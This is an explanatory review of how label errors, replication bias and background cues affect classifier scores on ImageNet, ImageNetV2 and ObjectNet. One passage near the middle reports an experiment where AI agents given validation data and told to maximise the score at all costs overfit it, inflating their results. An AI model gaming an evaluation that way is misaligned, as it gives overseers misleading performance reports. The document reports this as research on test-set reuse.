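A model's score can also depend on how images are batched and how its answers are matched to classes. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o images in batches of ten, it scored 76% on batches of mixed classes and 86% on batches from a single class, because it tended to give every image in a batch the same label. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave an answer outside the list of classes 27% of the time. Earlier researchers had marked such answers wrong, but matching them to the nearest class raised the model's score from 43% to 53%.

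Sometimes the labels and the lack of special training affect accuracy together. An expert had relabelled 159 images from four classes in the weasel family. EVA-02 led GPT-4o on these images by 74% to 64% with the original labels, but GPT-4o led by 84% to 81% with the expert's labels. GPT-4o's lead was only six images, which is too few to show that it is better at classifying these animals.

### Label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

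Researchers have built many other tests around ImageNet's classes to measure how accurately classifiers label new photographs. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. If these tests have worse labels than ImageNet, the labels account for some of the drop in classifiers' accuracy on them.

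Volkov and colleagues estimated how many bad labels the derived tests contain without relabelling them. They used GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, let $m$ be the share of these shared answers that the corrected labels count as wrong. On the derived test, let $d$ be the share that disagree with its own labels, and $n$ the number of shared answers. The estimate is

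$$\text{bad labels} \approx (d - m)\times n$$

For ImageNetV2, $m$ is 4.74%, $d$ is 11.15% and $n$ is 6,801, which gives an estimated 436 bad labels among 10,000 images. For ObjectNet, the estimate is also 436, among 18,574 images. Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds because they exclude every image on which the two models disagree.

These estimates are lower bounds only if the models make shared mistakes at the same rate on both sets of photographs. Volkov and colleagues state this assumption, but distribution shift calls it into question. If the new photographs are harder, the two models will agree on wrong answers more often, and the formula will count the extra mistakes as bad labels. If the true rate of shared mistakes on ImageNetV2 were 7.9% instead of 4.7%, the estimate would fall by half, and at 11.15% it would be zero. The assumption is least believable for ObjectNet, whose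 makers set out to photograph objects in ways that are rare in ImageNet.

The comparison is also uneven because the shared answer could match any of several corrected labels on ImageNet, while the test sets derived from it mostly record one label per image. Some of the 436 "bad" labels in ImageNetV2 may be correct but incomplete.

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of their classifier's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels. The share on the original ImageNet images was 44%, a difference well within chance. So bad labels account for roughly half of a top classifier's apparent mistakes on either set. If there are more apparent mistakes per image on ImageNetV2, both bad labels and real mistakes are probably more common there.

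Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 comes from images with several valid labels. When they allowed each of 315 models as many guesses as an image had labels, the gap between ImageNetV2 and the original set shrank substantially. They also cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with 30.0% of the originals. Even if classifiers got all the additional multi-label images wrong, they would lose only 4.4 points, so this difference alone can't explain a fall of 11 points or more. The argument also requires the multi-label images in ImageNetV2 to be more crowded, or their recorded labels to be less prominent.

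### Which errors matter for a ranking

Scores fall when correct labels are missing, when the model is right but the recorded label is wrong, and when an image contains no ImageNet class. Duplicate images also lower scores. Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. Scores rise when a classifier has learned to repeat wrong labels or to guess which of several correct labels was recorded. For EVA-02, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, while for GPT-5.4 the decreases are clearly larger.

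When comparing two models, the size of these effects matters less than whether they are the same for both models. Correcting the labels added between 0.05 and 1.16 points to the accuracy of the three supervised classifiers in the table. A lead of less than about one point between two such classifiers could therefore come from the labels, although random variation in which 50,000 images were chosen accounts for only about a quarter of a point either way. For example, EVA-02's lead over EfficientNet-L2 was 1.5 points on the original labels and 0.9 on the corrected ones. Larger leads between similar classifiers are less likely to come from the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the overall order of the models they tested.

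An accuracy lead has to be larger to mean much when the models are of different kinds. EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP2-g by 0.3 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.8 points on the corrected ones. When one of the models is a multimodal language model, the choice of labels alone can change the gap by about six points, and the answer format can change it by several more.

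## ImageNetV2, a repeat of the test with new photographs

The audits relabeled existing photographs, whereas Recht and colleagues collected new ones to check for adaptive overfitting. They repeated the steps that had produced the validation set and gathered 10,000 images, ten per class, now called ImageNetV2. If the repeat had been perfect and nobody had overfitted, classifiers would have scored about the same on both sets, but their top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2.

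### How the team rebuilt the test

The team searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, using the same WordNet synonyms. They looked for photographs from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the organisers released the original data, and extended the search to July 2014 for classes with too few pictures. They avoided the original years because ImageNet might already have included the good pictures, and near-copies of its images would have been hard to remove. The drawback was that what people photographed could have changed by the later years. The team sorted the results by upload date rather than by relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking may rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such classifiers recognise. They collected 208,145 candidates.

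Mechanical Turk workers then filtered the candidates in grids of 48, following instructions very similar to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it as showing the class. Pictures of African elephants tended to score between 80% and 100%. Pictures for "nail", the metal fastener, scored much lower because workers often took the word to mean fingernails.

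The original organisers had not published how many votes each class needed. The team also could not rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012, and new workers might judge the same pictures differently. So the team included some original validation images in every grid and measured selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they then chose new images to match the distribution of selection frequencies among the old ones. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 60% and 80%, for example, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that band. The average selection frequency was 73% for the new set and 71% for the old one.

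Finally, the researchers looked at every picture and removed wrong labels, near-duplicates and pictures that looked unlike the original set. In one draft, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. They finished this review before running any classifier on the images. They later tested the drafts and found that the review had raised a standard network's accuracy by about 4 points, so it cannot have caused the drop.

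### Lower scores in nearly the same order

The team tested 67 classifiers, of which 64 were neural networks and three used Fisher vectors, a technique from before neural networks became dominant. The neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points. The table's last column gives the score predicted by a straight line that the team fitted to the results.

| Classifier | Original top-1 | New top-1 | Drop in points | Line's prediction |
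|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (highest original score) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 64.3% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 58.8% | 12.8 | 59.3% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors (best of three) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 18.8% |

The ranking of the 67 networks barely changed on the new images. Most networks moved two places or fewer, and none moved more than five. The top four changed places among themselves, but they all scored between 72.1% and 72.2% on the new images, too close for their order to be meaningful.

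Top-5 accuracy fell less, from 96.2% to 90.1% for PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018. Its score on the new photographs falls between those of the 2013 and 2014 competition winners on the old ones. Recht and colleagues describe the loss as equivalent to about five years of progress.

They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures in ten classes. Every classifier lost accuracy there too, by 3 to 15 points, and again the best ones lost the least.

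### Three possible sources of the drop

Write $L_S$ for a classifier's error rate on the original validation set $S$ and, as before, $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ for its error rate over the whole process behind that set. Let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the new set and the new process. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}$$

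Sampling error, the luck of which 10,000 images the new process yielded, is easy to rule out as the main cause. With that many images, chance moves a score by more than two points only about once in 10,000 times.

The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference in how the two test sets were made. For example, if the new workers accepted more cluttered pictures, every classifier would do worse, even one that had never been tuned to the original test set. The adaptivity gap is the effect of adaptive overfitting.

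Recht and colleagues could measure only the total drop in accuracy for each classifier, and a single total does not show how much comes from each gap. But they tested 67 classifiers, so they could also see how the drop changed from the weakest to the strongest.

### Why a slope above 1 counts against overfitting

If adaptive overfitting built up as researchers kept tuning, the later, highest-scoring classifiers should have the most inflated scores and therefore lose the most accuracy on new photographs. In the extreme case, scores on new photographs would have stopped rising years ago while scores on the old set kept rising.

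The results went the other way. In percentages, the fitted line is

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

For ResNet-152, the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured score was 67.0%. The slope of 1.11 means that a 10-point lead on the old photographs becomes a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. A network that scored 60% on the original set should lose 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% should lose 11.4. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19, so the slope is unlikely to be above 1 by chance. (The line fits only the neural networks. It misses the best Fisher vector classifier by more than five points, and a curve fits the whole range better.)

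Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 competition data and submitted their paper before the 2012 competition began. Its design may therefore not have been influenced by the 2012 validation images. Yet its accuracy fell 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, more than that of the best networks of 2018, whose designers had years to tune on the validation images.

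The argument from the slope is somewhat weaker than it looks, though, because harder images alone could raise the slope above 1. A harder test has fewer easy images that all good classifiers get right, so it tends to spread their scores further apart. Modest overfitting in the later networks could then have lowered the slope to 1.11 from a higher value.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting would not show up in the slope if it raised every classifier's original score equally. If tuning had added three points to each score, every classifier would lose three extra points on new photographs. The line would sit lower, but its slope would be the same.

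### Could tuning have raised every score equally?

Tuning can have this uniform effect, but it was tiny where researchers have measured it on images. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 30 versions of each of eight network designs for CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate. They picked the best version of each design twice, once by its score on separate validation images and once by its score on the test images, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times with different splits of the data. Picking on the test images raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, a similar amount for every design, and left the ranking of the designs unchanged.

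An effect of that size is negligible compared with a drop of 11 points. But 30 random trials are a mild form of tuning, because no trial uses the results of earlier ones. ImageNet researchers read one another's papers and built on methods that had scored well. The inflation was also larger on a language task with far fewer examples, where it reached 2.8 points for one model.

Recht and colleagues ran a more direct check on ImageNet. They set aside five batches of 50,000 training images, added the validation images to the training data to replace them, and trained a ResNet-50 for each batch. If long use as a test had made the validation images unusually easy for the ResNet-50 design, it should have done worse on these batches, which nobody had used as a test. Its top-5 accuracy on the five batches was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2.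 The training images come from more sources and may be slightly easier, which could hide a small inflation of the validation score but is very unlikely to hide one of about eight points.

Arora and Zhang put an upper limit on the effect by counting how much information a design could contain about the test images. They imagine an expert who fell asleep on the day the test set was created, and ask how many bits it would take to tell this expert how to rebuild a given network. The expert knows the standard techniques from before that day, so "train with momentum 0.9" is enough. Anything invented later has to be explained in full, because researchers may have adopted it because it did well on the test. If $k$ bits are enough, the network is one of roughly $2^k$ that $k$ bits can describe. With $N$ test images, it is very unlikely that any of these has a test error far below its true error. The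 possible gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/N}$.

Arora and Zhang needed between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe ResNet-152, which had a top-5 error of 4.49%, depending on how they counted. They conclude that its true error is at most 7.39% by the lowest count and 9.49% by the highest. Tuning could therefore have lowered its measured error by at most five points. In Recht and colleagues' test, the network's top-5 error rose by 6.5 points, from a higher starting error of 6.0%. Overfitting would probably not account for the whole rise even if the true error were at the upper limit, and limits of this kind are usually far above the true value.

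A fourth method needs no new photographs. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, shifted test images slightly so that a network that had classified them correctly got them wrong. They weighted these errors so that the total should match the ordinary error rate if the network's design was independent of the images. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two figures disagreed on the training images, as expected, and agreed on the test images. The method could have missed a small amount of overfitting, but its result is consistent with the others.

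### Why years of reuse did so little harm

In theory, reusing a test set thousands of times could make it worthless, so the lack of overfitting needs explaining. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers try only a narrow range of similar designs, which leaves few chances to exploit quirks of the test images. They also suggest that the field in effect counts a new result only when it beats the previous best, which limits how much researchers learn about the test from each attempt.

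Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related idea with AI agents as the researchers in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. One agent developed models for eight tasks, including ImageNet, and could see its score on a validation set after each attempt. A second agent summarised the recipe for the best model in a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent then rebuilt the model from only the note and the training data. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A note that lists a network type, an optimiser and a batch size can hold little detail about individual validation images, so most of the gains must have come from choices that also work on new data.

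Agents could overfit when they tried. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. These advantages disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from short notes. The agents' history is only a fraction of the ImageNet field's, but the experiment suggests that ordinary tuning is fairly safe, unlike deliberate exploitation of the validation data.

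### Three versions of the new set

The distribution gap is the most likely explanation, since sampling error is ruled out and overfitting probably explains little. Recht and colleagues had direct evidence that the gap could be large from two further test sets they built from the same Flickr candidates. The first version, described above, matched the selection frequencies of the original images. The second used ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and the third used the ten per class with the highest selection frequency.

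| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Ticked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The changes are relative to the original validation set and averaged over the classifiers. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website and the same years, and the researchers checked each version by hand. Yet accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first version and the third. That is roughly the whole range of scores among the networks published after AlexNet, excluding a few small ones designed to match AlexNet. The choice of how many workers must tick a picture, which most readers of a paper would skip over,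 changed the scores as much as several years of research had.

The third version alone would have suggested that ImageNet classifiers do slightly better on new photographs. Recht and colleagues based their main result on the first version because its selection frequencies were closest to those of the original images, and their conclusion about the size of the drop depends on that match.

The table also gives some reason to think that the new images were poorly matched to the originals. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, but classifiers did worse even on new images that averaged 85%. By interpolation between the second and third rows, the new images would have needed an average of about 90% to be as easy for classifiers as the originals.

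### How noisy votes made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. If 60% of all workers would tick a picture, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more out of ten will, making its selection frequency appear to be at least 80%. Other pictures get fewer votes than expected and look worse than they are. These errors average out over all pictures, but not over a set chosen by votes.

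The old and new pictures came from different pools. Raw Flickr results include many poor pictures, while ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of voting. A raw candidate that gets eight votes out of ten therefore has a fair chance of being a mediocre picture that scored high by luck, while an ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to be a good one that scored low by chance. As a result, matching old and new pictures by vote count will, on average, pair an old picture with a harder new one.

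Engstrom and colleagues compare this with two piles of coins, one of two-headed coins and one of ordinary coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the few ordinary coins that came up heads each time. These coins' results match those of the two-headed coins perfectly, but on the next ten flips they will come up heads about half the time. Similarly, the averages of 73% and 71% did not prove a good match, because the team had calculated the 73% from the same votes they had used to choose the pictures.

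A simple model shows how the error depends on the number of workers. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Assume that $s$ follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the raw pool and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. If $n$ workers vote on each picture and the team matches the results, the true selection frequencies of the chosen pictures follow this mixture:

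$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

The first term is the distribution the team wanted, and the second is the raw pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the average true selection frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet. With ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the matched set is distributed as if the team had drawn 71% of its images from the intended distribution and 29% from the raw pool without any vote. Its true average is about 57%, although the votes used for matching give an average of 60%. With 40 workers the raw pool's share falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero. The curves in this model are invented, so it explains the direction of the error but not its size in ImageNetV2.

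Engstrom and colleagues measured the size of this effect by collecting new votes. They had 40 workers judge each image, and mixed old and new images in the same grids so that workers could not tell which was which. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had appeared to lead by two points in the earlier votes.

Both averages were well above the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers and paid them more. To check that these changes had not caused the deficit, they repeated the matching on the original votes, using five of each picture's votes and setting the rest aside. The new set averaged 71% on the votes used for matching, the same as ImageNet, but 69% on the votes set aside. The drop also grew when they matched with fewer workers, as the model predicts, from about 12 points with ten workers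 to 14 with five.

### The corrected drop

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how classifiers would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched those of the original images. They gave more weight to results on the new images that workers ticked often and less to results on those they ticked rarely. They made the estimate in three ways.

- Using the 40 votes per image as they stood, they found that the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. This is still too large, because 40 votes are also noisy.
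- They then recalculated the estimate with one worker left out at a time, to see how it changed with the number of votes, and used the trend to correct for the remaining noise. The drop came to 4.6 points.
- Finally, they fitted curves for the true selection frequencies and for how accuracy depends on them, allowing for the randomness of the votes. This gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5 either way.

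By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency explain 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop (a figure uncertain by about 1.0 point), leaving 3.6 unexplained. This estimate depends on the choice of curves, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results with simpler and more complex ones. By all three estimates, at least half of the drop came from the matching.

Two further biases, which they did not model, might shrink the remainder. Some workers tick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise to the votes. Also, two groups of workers had approved the original images, one from 2010 to 2012 and one later, while only the later group had approved the new images. If the two groups applied slightly different standards, the original images would be easier because they satisfied both. Whatever is left after that could come from wrong labels, other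 differences between the photographs, or overfitting.

The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09 either way, so it is no longer clearly above 1. This fits the idea that harder images had widened the differences between classifiers. A slope of 1 is expected if overfitting does not grow with accuracy. But the range extends down to 0.92, and at that slope a 20-point lead on the old photographs would shrink to 18.4 points on new ones. The results therefore do not rule out overfitting that accounts for a small part of the progress since AlexNet.

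Classifiers did get far more of the new images wrong, and most of those images had correct labels. But the correction undermines the idea that accuracy falls by 11 points or more on photographs just like the old ones. Much of the drop occurred because the new photographs were less clear examples of their classes. Recht and colleagues had named slightly harder images as the likely cause, but they believed they had matched difficulty as far as the workers could judge it.

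Images that are harder for classifiers are not necessarily much harder for people. Recht and colleagues tested people on the CIFAR-10 images that classifiers most often misclassified, and average human accuracy was about the same on the new images as on the old. Shankar and colleagues later tested people on ImageNetV2 itself.

### What a repeat can settle

A repeated test is good for comparing classifiers because they are all tested on the same new photographs, so a mistake in choosing the photographs affects all the scores in much the same way. The classifiers' original ranking held on all three versions of ImageNetV2. According to Engstrom and colleagues, other researchers who rebuilt MNIST, a much older test of handwritten digits, also found lower scores and no sign of adaptive overfitting.

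A repeat of the test is much worse at measuring how far accuracy falls, because the score depends heavily on which new pictures its builders judge to be as hard as the old ones. It helps to collect more votes per picture, and to collect a second set of votes that isn't used to choose the pictures. Even if the old and new pictures matched perfectly on selection frequency, they would still differ in ways that the votes capture only in part, such as the size of the object or the angle of the camera. A faithful repeat also covers only the kinds of pictures that ImageNet already contains.

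Recht and colleagues recommend that organisers of future tests collect more images than they need, split them at random, and keep one part hidden for several years. The two parts would differ only by chance, so there would be no distribution gap, and any fall in accuracy on the hidden part too large to be chance would be due to overfitting.

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, already does something similar. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the final ranking uses a part they have never seen. Arora and Zhang cite a study of about a hundred of these competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, adds that the public scores predicted the final ranking very well, even though thousands of teams can enter a single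 competition. Its authors say they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm reusing test sets had done.

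## ObjectNet and other tests with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints

In photographs that people put online, like those in ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a chair tends to be upright, seen from the front, and in a room where one would expect a chair. To test classifiers without these regularities, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), paid people to photograph ordinary objects at home, and assigned the room, camera angle and object's orientation at random. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

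### How workers took the photographs

The team listed 420 common household objects and dropped those that were hard to move, dangerous, rare or confusing to describe. That left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

Nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers took the pictures with their phones. Each worker chose an object they owned from a short list of names. The list had almost no pictures, because pictures might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects. The phone then showed an animated box turning into the required position, with its faces labeled to match parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, lined it up with the box on the screen and photographed it. There were four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three camera angles (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 object rotations.

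If a random draw decides whether a teapot goes in the kitchen or the bedroom, the room doesn't help a classifier recognise the teapot. The randomisation was imperfect, however, because workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees and some objects are harder than others to balance on their side. An object's pose is therefore still a slight clue to what it is.

The ObjectNet team collected 95,824 pictures, checked every one and kept 50,000. In 23% of the pictures, a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a screen showing one. The team threw these out because they are very easy for classifiers. The checkers rejected other pictures only if they clearly broke the instructions, so pictures that people find difficult stayed in.

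ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to tune a model. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which makes ObjectNet images easier to spot in training data. Researchers remove the border before testing.

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). The newer ones did better on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two tests stayed about the same in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. It was right on 60% to 80% of the pictures in its best classes, such as plungers and safety pins, and on fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary check, seven people named the objects in the pictures with about 95% accuracy.

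### How much each control matters

Between the best and worst settings of each factor the team had randomised, ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera angle. The team concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop in accuracy.

The gaps are hard to interpret because of how the team calculated them. For each class, the team ranked the four rooms from best to worst by the classifier's performance, then averaged the results at each rank across classes. The best room for chairs could therefore be the worst for teapots. Ranking produces a gap even if the room makes no difference, because some room will come first by chance.

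A rough calculation shows how large that gap would be. The shared classes have about 164 images each, or 41 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error for 41 images is about 7 points, and the best of four equally easy rooms will on average beat the worst by 2.06 standard errors:

$$2.06\times\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times 0.71}{41}}\approx 0.146$$

That is almost 15 points, the same as the reported gap. The calculation treats all classes as equally hard, and allowing for their real differences lowers the figure to perhaps 12 or 13 points. For the three camera angles, luck alone would give a gap of about 9 or 10 points. The figures for rotation are even less certain, because with 50 rotations, each class has about three images per rotation.

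The room and the angle may still matter a great deal, but we can't tell how much from the ranking. A better method would be to rank the rooms using half of each class's images and measure the gap on the other half. Engstrom and colleagues solved a similar problem with ImageNetV2 by setting aside votes that weren't used to choose the pictures.

Barbu and colleagues also say that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if one keeps only the conditions where classifiers do better. This claim has the same weakness. Four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, more than three times the number of images in a typical class. Choosing the combinations where a classifier did well is therefore close to choosing the images it got right.

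The team also made a one-time exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures. With 8 images per class, its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had typically added about 37 points. The team took the small gains as evidence that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls and not because of some superficial feature of its pictures that a network could quickly learn. This result suggests that the problem is more than a change of camera, but it doesn't rule out clutter as a cause. Retraining the last layer only changes how a network combines the features it already detects, which would do little to help it pick out one object in a crowded room.

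### Did clutter cause the drop?

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that the test mixed two tasks. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a classifier that names an object other than the labelled one is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues had described ObjectNet's pictures as easy in this respect because the objects were near the centre and many of the backgrounds were fairly clear. Borji thought the pictures were more cluttered than ImageNet's but acknowledged that he had not measured this.

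In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet images from the classes shared with ImageNet, then ran six classifiers on the contents of the boxes. Top-1 accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on whole pictures, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

But the gain was only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures. Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than theirs, possibly because he did not average each classifier's predictions over several altered copies of a picture. With their code, the gain from cropping would probably be between the two figures. Borji calculated that even with a gain of 30 points, accuracy would be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Like Barbu and colleagues, he concluded that classifiers do very badly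 on ObjectNet.

Cropping changes several things at once, so the recovered accuracy can't all be attributed to clutter. Cropping removes the neighbouring objects and the room, which was one of the original controls, and makes the labelled object larger. Because Borji knew the label when he drew the box, the crop also shows which object the label refers to.

Two experiments suggest which of these matters. Borji trained three copies of a network on everyday photographs of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and sheep, and tested each copy on the kind of input it was trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole pictures, 78% with pictures cropped to a box around the object, and 80.3% with only the object's outline on a dark background. Surroundings therefore reduce accuracy even when a network has trained on pictures that include them.

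D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, tested the effects of the object's size and position separately from the effect of its background. They trained networks to recognise breeds of dog, a task where the background gives little clue to the breed. When they blacked out the background, the networks learned more from the same number of pictures. Centring the dogs and making them all the same size then helped very little. This suggests that much of Borji's gain came from removing the surroundings rather than from enlarging the object, although dogs in photographs vary less in size than household objects do.

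The 40 to 45 points can therefore be divided only roughly among their causes. Between 10 and 30 come from the surroundings, including clutter and the assigned room. Wrong labels probably account for a few more, since Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 2.3% of the images are mislabeled. The rest come from rotation, camera angle, unusual specimens and the quality of the snapshots. Borji noticed objects in dim light, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that people could identify only by reading it. Neither he nor Barbu and colleagues separated these effects from the effect of pose.

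Newer models do much better on ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g on the same 18,574 images to look for wrong labels. The two models gave the same answer for 11,916 images, and 91% of these shared answers matched the recorded label. Each model was therefore right on at least 58% of the images, twice ResNet-152's 29%. Their true scores are higher, because this minimum leaves out images that only one of them got right. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that using Borji's crops also improved the scores of a family of stronger networks, which had learned from larger collections of images.

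### How training rewards a background cue

An image's label doesn't identify which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs of cows show grass, green at the bottom of a picture is evidence for "cow", and a classifier that uses it will make fewer mistakes in training.

Suppose that a classifier has to tell cows from sea lions, and that both are equally common in the training photographs. Of the cow photographs, 90% show grass and 10% show sand. For sea lions it is the other way round. If the animal's shape and the scene are independent within each class, the correct way to combine them is to multiply their odds:

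$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{sea lion})}=\text{odds from shape}\times\text{odds from scene}$$

Grass multiplies the odds of a cow over a sea lion by 9, and sand divides them by 9. A cow close to the camera, whose shape gives odds of 100 to 1, is still classified as a cow on sand, at about 11 to 1. A cow far away, whose shape gives odds of only 5 to 1, is classified as a cow on grass, at 45 to 1, but as a sea lion on sand, at 9 to 5.

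The last answer, "sea lion", is wrong for this cow, but 9 in 14 training pictures with that faint outline on sand do show sea lions. The same answer would also usually be correct for such pictures in a held-out test with the same proportions of grass and sand.

A neural network does not calculate these odds explicitly and may give the scene too much weight. Grass is a large patch of fairly uniform colour and texture, while cows come in many colours and positions, so a network may learn to rely on grass first. It could then also misclassify a plainly visible cow.

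In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona illustrate the problem with three photographs of cows, which they gave to a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, "cow" was the top label. For cows on a beach, the top five labels all described water, the seashore or the absence of people. For a third photograph, also by the sea, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow". This is much weaker evidence than the paper's main experiment. There are only three pictures, and the service labelled scenes as well as objects, so correct labels such as "beach" may have pushed "cow" out of the top five.

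### Animals at unfamiliar camera locations

Biologists leave cameras in the wild that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures have the same background, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a network on camera-trap pictures of animals from ten locations, taken on even-numbered days. One test used pictures from the same locations on odd-numbered days, and the other used pictures from nine new locations. All the cameras were in one region, so the species were the same in both tests.

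| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 140% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations. Cropping the images to the animals reduced errors at both old and new locations and halved the gap between them in percentage points, so the background probably caused a good part of the problem. But the error rate still grew by at least as large a factor with the crops. Either the network had learned something else that did not carry over to new locations, or the strips of background left around each animal were enough to mislead it.

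The new locations also differed in lighting, type of camera and distance to the animals. Some cameras used infrared at night and others a white flash. The species were similarly common overall at the two groups of locations, but each location had its own mix. The test at familiar locations may have been unusually easy, because the same coyote could walk past the same camera on consecutive days.

Training on more pictures from the same ten locations did not close the gap. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures and 83.4% with all of them. The extra pictures showed more animals but against the same backgrounds, so the network learned little more about how the animals look elsewhere. Beery and colleagues expected that training on far more than ten locations would help.

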